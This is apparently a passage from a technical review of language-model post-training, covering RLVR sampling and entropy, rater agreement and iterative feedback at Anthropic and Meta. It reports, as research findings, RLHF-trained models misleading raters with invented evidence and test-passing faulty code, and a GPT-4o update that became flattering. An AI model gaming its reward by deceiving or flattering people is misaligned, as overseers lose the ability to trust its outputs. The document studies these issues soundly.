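Yu's team's remedy, called dynamic sampling, discards any group of answers that is all right or all wrong and has the model try more problems until the batch is full of mixed groups. They tested it on a Qwen 2.5 base model with 32 billion parameters. Plain GRPO scored 30 per cent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, four other changes raised the score to 42 per cent, and dynamic sampling then raised it to 50 per cent. The team added the changes one after another, so the gain from dynamic sampling might have been larger or smaller in a different order. The eight-point gain equals between two and three of the competition's 30 problems.

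At a pass rate of 95 per cent, the model has to try about three problems to find one that gives a signal, and at 99 per cent about thirteen. The team still reached the same accuracy sooner with dynamic sampling, partly because a few very long answers take up most of the generation time anyway. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling did not improve accuracy with groups of eight answers. That paper suggests the filter may remove a problem's correct answers and leave the inferior ones, but this does not match DAPO's rule, which keeps or drops a whole group.

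Dynamic sampling also discards most hard problems, as *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out, so training concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts on average, the chance of at least one success is only 8 per cent in eight attempts, but 47 per cent in 64. *Reinforce-Ada* therefore varies the number of attempts per problem. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) instead gives more weight to the few correct answers to hard problems. Both methods help the model learn more from the same problem set, but it still learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

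### Training curves with a ceiling

To find out how far such training can go, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. Extra computing power went into further passes over the same training problems. The pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve,

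R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the computing power used, R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one comparison, B was about 2 for their best recipe. At that value, the model has made 80 per cent of its gain at twice C_mid, 94 per cent at four times and 98 per cent at eight times.

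The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely matched the results from the next 50,000. The ceiling for the best recipe was a pass rate of 0.61, and repeated runs gave values within about 0.02 of each other.

Changing the training method raised the ceiling on the same problems. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it, and a much larger model overtook the small one with a sixth of the computing power. Permanently dropping any problem that the model had solved at least 90 per cent of the time raised the ceiling too, which suggests that these problems had been holding training back. However, when Khatri and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from the finished recipe, the ceiling hardly changed, so dropping solved problems may add little to a recipe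 that is already good. They leave the effect of more problems to future work, so their curves do not show whether a larger set would raise the ceiling.

A fitted ceiling can also be misleading if training stopped before the curve flattened. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears so late that most training runs never reach it. Over the range it examined, a straight line in the logarithm of computing power fitted about as well as the S-shaped curve. Both predicted results well for mathematics up to twice the computing power, and less reliably for programming and planning. The straight line must fail eventually, because no pass rate can exceed 100 per cent, but a good fit to the early part of a run does not show when it will fail.

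### Falling entropy

One explanation for the plateau is that the model stops trying different things. Researchers measure this with the entropy of its next-token probabilities, H, which is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when the model is certain of the next one. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy dropped sharply early in training and that test performance followed

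R = −a e^H + b.

The quantity e^H is roughly the number of tokens the model chooses between at each point. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.7, for example, going from three options to two raises performance from 0.4 to 0.5, and going from two to one raises it to 0.6. Entropy is then zero and can't fall further, so performance can't rise above b − a. The loss of entropy also leaves some groups of attempts without a training signal, because eight identical attempts at a problem all get the same score, even if they are wrong.

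Entropy falls because most of the tokens that earn a positive advantage were already probable, and training makes them more so. Rewarding a rare token has the opposite effect. Cui and colleagues therefore limited the updates on the tokens that reduce entropy most, using two methods called Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the training software, gives average scores on seven mathematics tests:

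| Method | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| DAPO's remedy (Clip-Higher) | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

The training problems came from the DAPO collection. If all the runs used the same problems, the algorithm caused at least 6 points of the larger model's shortfall.

DAPO's remedy is to raise the limit on how much one update may increase a token's probability, from the usual 20 per cent to 28 per cent. Under the usual limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 is hardly restricted. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that the higher limit prevents the collapse in entropy but not a later stall in performance.

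Other experiments also suggest that entropy matters, but they cast doubt on a simple law linking it to performance. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), GRPO's test score levelled off after about 175 steps, when its entropy had largely run out, while a method that kept entropy stable went on improving. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) found that performance was best at an intermediate level of entropy. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the ranking of methods by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. One method drove entropy almost to zero early on and still solved 71 per cent of MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

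The same paper describes how Clip-Cov failed in a long run. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 60.8 per cent at step 3,600 to 0.2 per cent at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and only 1 per cent still gave a final answer in the required form. In nearly every group, all the answers then failed, so the model got almost no signal to help it recover.

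Part of the disagreement may come from measuring entropy token by token. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, distinguishes variety in wording from variety in problem-solving strategies. A model can phrase its answers in many ways while using only one method. In one of the paper's examples, strategy entropy fell from 2.77 to 2.14 while token entropy rose from 6.85 to 7.27. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues from theory that this narrowing of strategies eventually lowers accuracy if training continues after performance stops improving.

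### Training on very few problems

Reinforcement learning tolerates repeated problems better than pretraining tolerates repeated text. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) kept the total amount of training fixed and varied the number of different problems, with the same mix of difficulty each time. Training on a twenty-fifth as many problems, 25 times each, did not significantly worsen test performance, but training on a hundredth as many, 100 times each, made the model overfit. In pretraining, the benefit of repetition starts to fade after about four passes. Reinforcement learning probably tolerates more repetition because the model writes new attempts on every pass, so only the question and its answer are repeated.

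In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen 2.5 mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. Its score on MATH500 rose from 36.0 per cent to a best of 74.0 per cent. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one gave 75.2 per cent.

The model got the training problem almost always right within 100 steps, but its average score on six mathematics tests rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. When it was trained on a different problem, its score rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Training may have been able to continue because the model still made occasional mistakes. Each batch held 128 copies of the problem with eight attempts at each, so by the zero-signal formula, about ten of the 128 groups would still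 contain a mistake at a pass rate of 99 per cent. Wang and colleagues also rewarded the model for keeping its entropy up, and without that reward it improved little after step 150. After about 1,400 steps, its solutions to the training problem mixed correct working with multilingual gibberish, but its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate.

Much of the improvement had little to do with learning mathematics. When the researchers rewarded only entropy and never checked an answer, the MATH500 score still rose to 63.4 per cent. The untrained model often failed to give a final answer in the expected form, and the researchers attribute a large part of the gain from training, on either one problem or the full set, to correcting this. Training on some problems, including the one about the sail, gave a clear gain beyond that.

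Results for other models are further evidence that one problem is not enough. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average score rose from 17.5 to only 19.0 with one problem and 19.8 with 1,209. A small Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1 to write long solutions rose from 37.4 to 44.3 with one problem, 46.8 with four and 47.9 with sixteen. Additional problems seem to matter more once a model has no easy formatting faults left to correct.

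### New ability or greater reliability

If one problem can release so much performance, the ability may have been there already. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem with pass rate p, this is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable on average while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 10 per cent of the time and, after training, solve the first 90 per cent of the time and the second never. Its average pass@1 would rise from 10 to 45 per cent, but its average pass@64 would fall from almost 100 to 50 per cent.

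Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, across several families of models and in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when allowed a few attempts at each problem, but the base models did better when allowed many. The reasoning in the trained models' answers already appeared among the answers the base models could produce. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what such training can achieve, whereas fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can add new ways of reasoning.

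*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, and it solved them on 23.5 per cent of single attempts, so they were not far beyond its ability. The paper also found that longer training added a modest improvement in reasoning, on top of a much larger improvement in format.

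Large values of k can overstate a base model's ability, because some of its varied answers may be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a thousand random guesses would include the right one 63 per cent of the time. Yue's evidence that the trained models' reasoning was already available to the base model does not depend on lucky answers, so it is stronger than the results at large k.

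The main opposing evidence is ProRL, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues. As Khatri and colleagues summarise it, Liu's team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, with measures to maintain entropy and occasional resets. They reported solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training with a curriculum.

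Both sides could be right about their own experiments. Suppose the base model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts. Groups of 16 attempts would almost never contain a success, so training on that problem alone would achieve almost nothing. But if practice on easier problems raised the pass rate to one in a hundred, about 15 per cent of groups would contain a success, and the model could start to learn from it. A pass@256 test of the base model would usually miss the ability, so a later success would look new. Whether it counts as new is partly a matter of definition, but either way the trained model can solve the problem. A short run on problems of one kind leaves little room for this gradual improvement, which may explain why ProRL's longer and more varied training had a different result.

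Raising pass@1, the accuracy of a single answer, may still lower pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* argues that it always does. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, DAPO gave a 7-billion-parameter model its best pass@1 on MATH500, 77.2 per cent, but its pass@64 was 92.6 per cent, while two other methods reached 94.8 and 94.0 per cent. SCOPE-RL did better than other reinforcement learning methods on both measures, so a better algorithm can at least reduce the loss in pass@k.

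### New problems and generated tasks

A developer can also keep adding problems, which takes little work for some tasks. A program can write multiplication problems, compute the answers, and use longer numbers whenever the model's pass rate rises above one half. Nearly every group would then give a signal, but the model would only be learning to multiply. Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics improved results on other mathematics tests, hardly changed those on programming and science, and made larger models worse at logic puzzles. New problems therefore have to cover new skills as well as be harder. When Khatri's team trained a model on mathematics and programming together, it improved steadily at both.

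Tan and colleagues see this as the main difference from board games, where a program that plays against itself keeps producing new positions to learn from. Language models have no comparable environment for general text, so developers depend on problem sets that people have put together. Formal mathematics, the field of AlphaProof, is an exception because a program can check any proof. Software comes fairly close because a program's tests can score a model's changes to it.

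Some editing can also make existing questions checkable. For DAPO, Yu's team had a language model rewrite problems so that every answer was a whole number. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new version asked for a + b + c, which a program can check without recognising different ways of writing the same expression.

Problems written by a model also need correct answers, and a wrong answer may do more harm than a missing one. Wang and colleagues tried several accepted answers for the problem about the sail. Its original answer, 12.8, was slightly off, as the exact value is close to 12.7. The model reached 74.8 per cent on MATH500 when the accepted answer was 12.8 and 73.4 per cent when it was 12.7. It reached 64.4 per cent, about the same as with no answer check, when the accepted answer was 929,725, which it never produced. It reached only 57.0 per cent when the accepted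 answer was 4, a wrong answer that it sometimes gave and could therefore learn to repeat.

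## Studies of how far human raters agree

Developers still need human raters because no program can check the answers to most questions people ask a language model, such as how to tell whether an egg is fresh. Two careful raters comparing the same two answers often choose differently. A reward model can't match both raters when they disagree, so the rate at which raters agree gives a rough idea of the highest accuracy the model can reach on their labels.

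### From an agreement rate to a ceiling

Suppose two raters agree on 72 per cent of comparisons, which is a typical figure. If all the comparisons are equally hard, and each rater independently picks the better answer with probability q, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.72, so q ≈ 0.83.

A reward model that always identified the better answer would then match a single rater's labels 83 per cent of the time. But raters would also agree 72 per cent of the time if they always agreed on 44 per cent of comparisons and chose at random on the other 56 per cent, where they would agree half the time. In that case even a perfect reward model would match only 72 per cent of the labels, because it couldn't predict the random choices. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, so the limit is between 72 and 83 per cent. More labels of the same kind average out noise and bring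 a reward model closer to this limit, but they don't raise it.

### Published rates from 2019 to 2023

Early agreement was poor. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), hired labellers chose the best of four texts. Their choices matched those of one of the paper's authors about 40% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), OpenAI's next team responded by giving its labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and by keeping an open channel to them.

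In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), freelance labellers compared two summaries of a Reddit post. They agreed with each other 72 per cent of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time, give or take four points. The researchers' rate ranged from about 65 per cent for two summaries by the same RLHF-trained model to 80 per cent when one summary came from a weaker model and the other from a person. It rose to about 95 per cent when they discussed the comparisons. Many disagreements therefore probably came from missed details, although the researchers may also have persuaded each other.

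*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, for which about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. They agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of raters whose labels they had trained on with 72.4 per cent accuracy, and those of other raters with 69.6 per cent. By the calculation above, the ceiling was between 73 and 84 per cent, so these reward models may have been almost at the ceiling or as much as 11 points below it. The small drop for new raters suggests that most of what the models had learned was not specific to individual raters.

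Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with them on about 63 per cent of roughly 320 comparisons. The team had selected crowdworkers for how well they wrote, not screened them for agreement.

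*Llama 2* (2023) gives a different kind of figure. Three people rated each pair of answers from finished models on a seven-point scale, for about 4,000 prompts, and Meta measured their agreement with a statistic called Gwet's AC2. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) gives the formula:

AC2 = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ),

where Aₒ is the observed agreement, with partial credit for ratings that are close, and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Meta's values ran from 0.37 to 0.55 and were lowest when the two models were about equally good. A similar correction for two-way choices, with chance at 50 per cent, turns OpenAI's 72 per cent into 0.44 and Anthropic's 63 per cent into 0.26. The comparison is only rough, because AC2 estimates chance differently and gives that partial credit. Meta's figure also describes its evaluation of finished models and may not apply to its training comparisons.

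### Specialist raters and filtered ratings

Reported agreement is much higher for some newer datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons collected by Nvidia, each judged by three to five people. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, work experience in software to judge programming, and fluency to judge other languages. They could search the web but not use language models. Agreement, measured as weighted kappa (another statistic that corrects for chance), was between 0.86 and 0.90 in every category.

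But Nvidia calculated these values after keeping only the three closest ratings of each pair, then dropping pairs on which even those three differed widely. This can create agreement where there was none. If five people guess between two options, at least three always make the same guess, so keeping the closest three would give perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on Nvidia's six-level scale, but it still raises the values.

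*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) kept every rating in the original HelpSteer2 data and found a weighted kappa of 0.39, while Nvidia reports 0.88 for its later, filtered preference version. Filtering may not explain the whole gap, because raters scored each answer separately for the original dataset but compared them directly for the later one. The 2023 survey mentions evidence that ratings and rankings of the same answers can imply different preferences.

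Careful specialist labels seem to be worth having. The best standard reward models that Wang's team at Nvidia trained on HelpSteer3 scored 82.4 per cent on RM-Bench and 73.7 per cent on JudgeBench. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 26 million comparisons, scored 82.6 and 73.4 per cent. Wang's team used less than a six-hundredth as many comparisons, but it started from a 70-billion-parameter model, so label quality was not the only difference.

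People agree more when a question has a definite answer. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), master's students in science and technology marked solutions as right or wrong against a reference answer, and their verdicts matched those of GPT-4o mini 91 to 95 per cent of the time. For open comparisons, the agreement rate depends heavily on how researchers count ties. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports that raters called 39 of 96 pairs equally good, and that their preference on the other 57 matched an automated correctness score 72 per cent of the time. Counting each tie as half a match would lower the rate to 63 per cent.

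### What a majority vote buys

If each rater is right with probability q, and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q).

With q at 0.83, as in the example of equally hard comparisons, a developer who can pay for 60,000 labels has these options:

| Raters per comparison | Correct labels | Expected agreement with a researcher | Comparisons labelled |
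|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 72% | 60,000 |
| 3 | 92% | 78% | 20,000 |
| 5 | 96% | 81% | 12,000 |

The third column assumes that the researcher is also right 83 per cent of the time. OpenAI's summarisation team found that agreement with researchers rose from 72 per cent for single raters to 77 per cent for majorities of three, close to the calculated 78. If people had disagreed only on pairs where they choose at random, voting would not have raised agreement.

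The team still usually bought one label per comparison, to cover more comparisons. That was probably sensible for training, because by the earlier bit count for noisy labels, three labels on three different pairs carry about 1.0 bit in total, while a majority vote of three on one pair carries about 0.6. The team also found that leaving out low-confidence labels, or labels from raters who agreed less with the researchers, did not improve its reward models.

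Majority votes are more useful for test data. A perfect reward model would agree with 83 per cent of single labels and 96 per cent of majority votes of five raters. If a model's accuracy levels off at 80 per cent on single labels, the test labels may therefore be limiting the score.

### Why raters disagree

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) surveys research on disagreement among raters and traces it to the data (such as an ambiguous text), the task (such as a badly worded question) and the raters themselves. The survey also separates random variation from systematic variation, because a model can only learn the systematic part.

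Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They selected pairs on which raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. These made up 39 per cent of MultiPref and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples and recorded the apparent causes, often several for one pair. The main ones were:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
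|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

One unclear prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server. Of the two answers, one described a server and the other imitated one. Both are reasonable, and a developer could reduce this kind of disagreement between raters by writing clearer prompts.

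Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the answers and did not ask the raters. The researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6. A rater who prefers the longer answer today might choose the shorter one tomorrow, and only asking the same people again would show how stable their preferences are.

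Some disagreement comes from asking raters to judge helpfulness and safety in a single question. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.7 per cent of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.0 per cent on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety when they judged these separately. The student raters in *RMB* (2024) agreed on 70 per cent of comparisons for helpfulness and 86 per cent for harmlessness. Separate questions make the labels more reliable, but someone still has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

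Averaging raters' labels reduces random error but also hides differences in taste. Suppose 60 per cent of labels favour a short answer about eggs over a detailed one. The short answer may be better for everyone, with raters misjudging it 40 per cent of the time, or 40 per cent of people may really want the detail. Standard reward-model training fits the average preference in the data, as Pukdee and colleagues show, so it would give the short answer the same advantage in both cases, ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 points, and reinforcement learning would push the model towards short answers for everybody. With enough raters, a majority vote would almost always favour the short answer too. That is the right result if the other labels are mistakes, but if they reflect real preferences, two users in five get an answer they like less.

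A reward model can score one answer well above another even when raters disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, which use a five-point scale. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed, and by 1.34 when they had strong and opposite preferences. Reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer were better at detecting disagreement, but the developer still has to find out which answer a particular user wants.

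### Raters misled by better-sounding answers

Judging may also become harder as answers improve. Anthropic's reward models were less accurate on pairs in which both answers scored highly. The researchers suggest that raters may find good answers harder to tell apart. They also give two possible reasons that don't concern the raters' ability: the training data contained few good answers, and two high-scoring answers are usually close in quality.

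Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested human raters on tasks with known answers. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument for that answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. Each group judged answers to 250 questions. The answers came from models with about 7 billion parameters, before and after RLHF, and the raters did not know which version had written them.

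Raters approved of 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after RLHF, though the answers were hardly more often correct. Their own errors increased:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, preferences of chatbot users | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
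| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the few tests a rater was likely to try. Raters spent at least as long on these answers as on those from before RLHF. A model trained with rewards for actual correctness misled them far less often, which suggests that the problem came from flawed rewards rather than reinforcement learning itself.

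In the worst case, the raters did worse than guessing. Adding raters and taking a majority vote improves accuracy only when raters are right more often than wrong. If each rater were right 41.5 per cent of the time on every question, with independent errors, a majority of three would be right 37 per cent of the time and a majority of five 34 per cent.

The experiment used small models and tight time limits, and it did not compare raters of different ability. The programming reward was also easy to exploit because a program only had to pass two simple tests. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because their raters checked programs in much the same way, but a developer with a full set of tests would not have this problem.

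Experts with more time should catch more errors, and so might raters with an AI assistant that criticises answers, writes tests or argues the other side. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies had not tested such assistants on subtle, misleading errors. AI judges that replace people have their own biases, and Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers. On pairs where all three human raters had agreed, the AI judges in *RMB* matched them between 76 and 98 per cent of the time, depending on the judging method and the test.

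Consistent judgements are not always good ones. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) studied how people and models weigh the soundness, contribution and presentation of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. GPT-4o's judgements had about a quarter as much random variation as the human reviewers', but it weighed the criteria somewhat differently. In Wen's programming task, raters' verdicts correlated more strongly with each other (0.63) than with whether the program worked (0.49). The raters evidently shared some mistakes, and shared mistakes raise the agreement rate just as shared correct verdicts do.

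### Reward models that outdo their raters

A reward model can be more accurate than the raters whose choices it learns from, because the random errors of many raters partly cancel. Anthropic trained its largest reward model to predict crowdworkers' choices, and the model's choices matched those of the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers' did. This result came from the same 320 or so comparisons, which the researchers suspected were not typical. The model had also gone through a round of preference training before it was trained on the crowdworkers' labels, which may account for some of its advantage.

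Even without that earlier training, a reward model can outdo its raters, as the arithmetic of random errors shows. If a share f of labels is reversed at random, an answer that raters would otherwise prefer with probability p wins with probability

f + (1 − 2f)p.

If 30 per cent of labels are reversed, a 90 per cent preference for one answer becomes 66 per cent, and a 60 per cent preference becomes 54 per cent. Most labels still favour the better answer, so a reward model can learn the right order from enough data. This helps explain why the reward models that Shen, Sharma and Qin trained on partly reversed labels kept most of their accuracy. However, the preference's margin above 50 per cent shrinks to two fifths of its original size, so the developer needs about six times as many labels to detect it.

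Combining ratings does not remove errors that raters share. For example, Anthropic did not expect its crowdworkers to check every fact, so they often preferred replies with broken web links.

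## The record of deployed models

Most experiments on human feedback stop after one round, but a company with a deployed model can keep collecting feedback for as long as it is willing to pay. Anthropic in 2022 and Meta in 2023 published unusually full accounts of doing so. There is much less evidence about pretraining at full scale, and it comes mainly from press reports, benchmark scores and remarks by developers' employees.

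### Anthropic's weekly updates

Anthropic's crowdworkers mostly compared replies from models with 52 billion parameters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* groups the comparisons by how the models produced the replies. The earliest replies came from a model trained to imitate how it behaved when given a helpful prompt. Anthropic then used a reward model to pick the best of several replies, usually 16. Finally, it switched to models trained with RLHF, which it updated roughly weekly for about five weeks.

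| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best of several replies | 52,000 | 70% |
| RLHF models, updated weekly | 22,000 | 67% |

The same reward model, trained on all three sets, produced all three accuracy figures, so the decline was not caused by the model getting worse over time. Its advantage over guessing shrank from 24 percentage points to 17 because better replies were harder to tell apart. When a reward model fails to predict a label, the rater may have made a mistake, but the label may also reflect something the model has yet to learn, so the lower accuracy doesn't make the later comparisons less useful.

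Each week the team collected comparisons of replies from its best current models, mixed them with the old ones, and trained new reward models and language models on the mixture. It wanted to add examples of very good replies, where the reward model's scores were least reliable. The problem had appeared in an earlier test, in which the researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train a language model and the other to check it. The two reward models agreed well for about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores than the other. The labels in this test came from people, whereas Gao's team found a similar gap with an artificial judge.

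RLHF also makes a model's replies less varied, so Anthropic gave the crowdworkers several versions at once. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models from the weekly updates to those trained only on the older comparisons. But the newer models had about 20 per cent more data and better training settings, so the team also ran the equal-size comparison described earlier. One dataset in that test had 44,000 comparisons from the starting model, and the other had about 15,000 from each of the three sources.

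Even that test can't rule out that the raters affected the result. The crowdworkers changed during the project, and Anthropic thought they had probably become better at the task, so the newer comparisons may have had better labels as well as better replies. The crowdworkers' preferences between successive models also didn't match the reward model's predictions. Five weeks is a short time, and the 22,000 comparisons came from perhaps 5,500 conversations, too few to tell how long fresh feedback would keep helping.

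### Fourteen batches for Llama 2

Meta collected far more comparisons, 1,418,091 in total. Its raters wrote prompts, compared two answers to each, and delivered their comparisons in weekly batches. The first of the 14 batches reported in *Llama 2* had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, more than twice as many as Anthropic's whole helpfulness collection. Meta added about 1.5 million comparisons from public sources, mostly votes on Stack Exchange.

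Before collecting this data, Meta had stopped buying example answers for fine-tuning at 27,540. Its researchers had checked 180 examples by hand and found that the model's answers were often as good as those written by people. They decided that raters' time was better spent on comparisons. The decision was as much about money as about learning, but it fits the experiments in which the style of answers stops improving early.

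Reward-model accuracy, by contrast, was still rising when the last batch of comparisons came in. Meta trained for only one pass over the data because more passes had led to overfitting in earlier experiments, so the improvement had to come from new comparisons rather than repeated ones.

The accuracy itself was modest. On Meta's own helpfulness comparisons, the final helpfulness reward model was right 63.2 per cent of the time, and the average hides large differences between easy and hard pairs:

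| How much better the rater found the preferred answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |

As Llama 2 improved, raters more often found the two answers nearly equal. That alone can lower the reward model's accuracy. Suppose the four kinds of pair, from the clearest to the closest, make up 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a batch. The reward model in the table would be right 70 per cent of the time, but only 62 per cent if the shares were reversed. A developer who tested each week's reward model only on that week's data could therefore conclude that learning had stopped when only the test had become harder. Meta avoided this by setting aside 1,000 comparisons from every batch and testing on all of them together.

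Meta sampled answers from its latest models for the same reason as Anthropic. It warned that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on kinds of answer the model has not seen, so it gathered new comparisons before each round of tuning. Meta trained five successive RLHF versions. Up to the third, each version learned only from answers sampled from the one before it, and the third was worse than its predecessors at some things, such as writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions and reported considerable improvement, though it gave no figures. Recent data seem to work best alongside old data, at least for skills that the latest samples don't exercise.

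Meta argued that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model directly produces a better language model. The overoptimisation experiments give reasons to doubt that the link is so direct. Comparing the five versions can't show whether Meta was right either, because they differed in training method as well as data. The last version added PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to a procedure that had previously relied on selecting the best of several sampled answers.

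*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes repeated collection of human feedback as effective but expensive and slow. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found no further information on how human preferences entered the training of Meta's later models. This slightly understates Meta's disclosure, since its 2024 report on Llama 3 describes six rounds of post-training, each with new preference labels. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons available at the time but used only the most recent batches for DPO.

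### Feedback from users and from checkers

Users, as well as paid raters, now supply fresh judgements. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, said it trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit by rewarding it when the user accepts a suggestion and penalising it when the user rejects one. The training method needs feedback on the current model's suggestions, so Cursor releases new versions several times a day. It reported that the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

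Multiplying the two changes gives

0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01,

so for the same number of opportunities, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. The model had mostly learned when to keep quiet. That is a real benefit to a programmer who dislikes interruptions, but it isn't evidence that the model wrote better code.

OpenAI had a worse experience with user feedback in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. The ratings were recent, plentiful and nearly free, but they reflected many users' taste for flattery, so collecting more of them would have made the problem worse.

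Developers can also keep the judge up to date without new human labels. The Chinese developer Moonshot reported in 2025 that its model Kimi K2 judged its own answers to open-ended questions during reinforcement learning. Moonshot kept retraining the judge on the model's latest attempts at tasks with checkable answers, hoping this would also improve its judgement on the open-ended questions.

Developers have also been adding tasks. DeepSeek's report on V3.2, from December 2025, describes more than 1,800 artificial environments and 85,000 difficult prompts for training models to use tools. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a set of files and programs, in which a model acts and a test scores the result. The company used more than a tenth as much computing power for post-training as for pretraining, and reported that performance had kept improving as it increased the amount used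 for post-training. It did not separate the effect of adding tasks from the effect of making more attempts at each task.

### Orion, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

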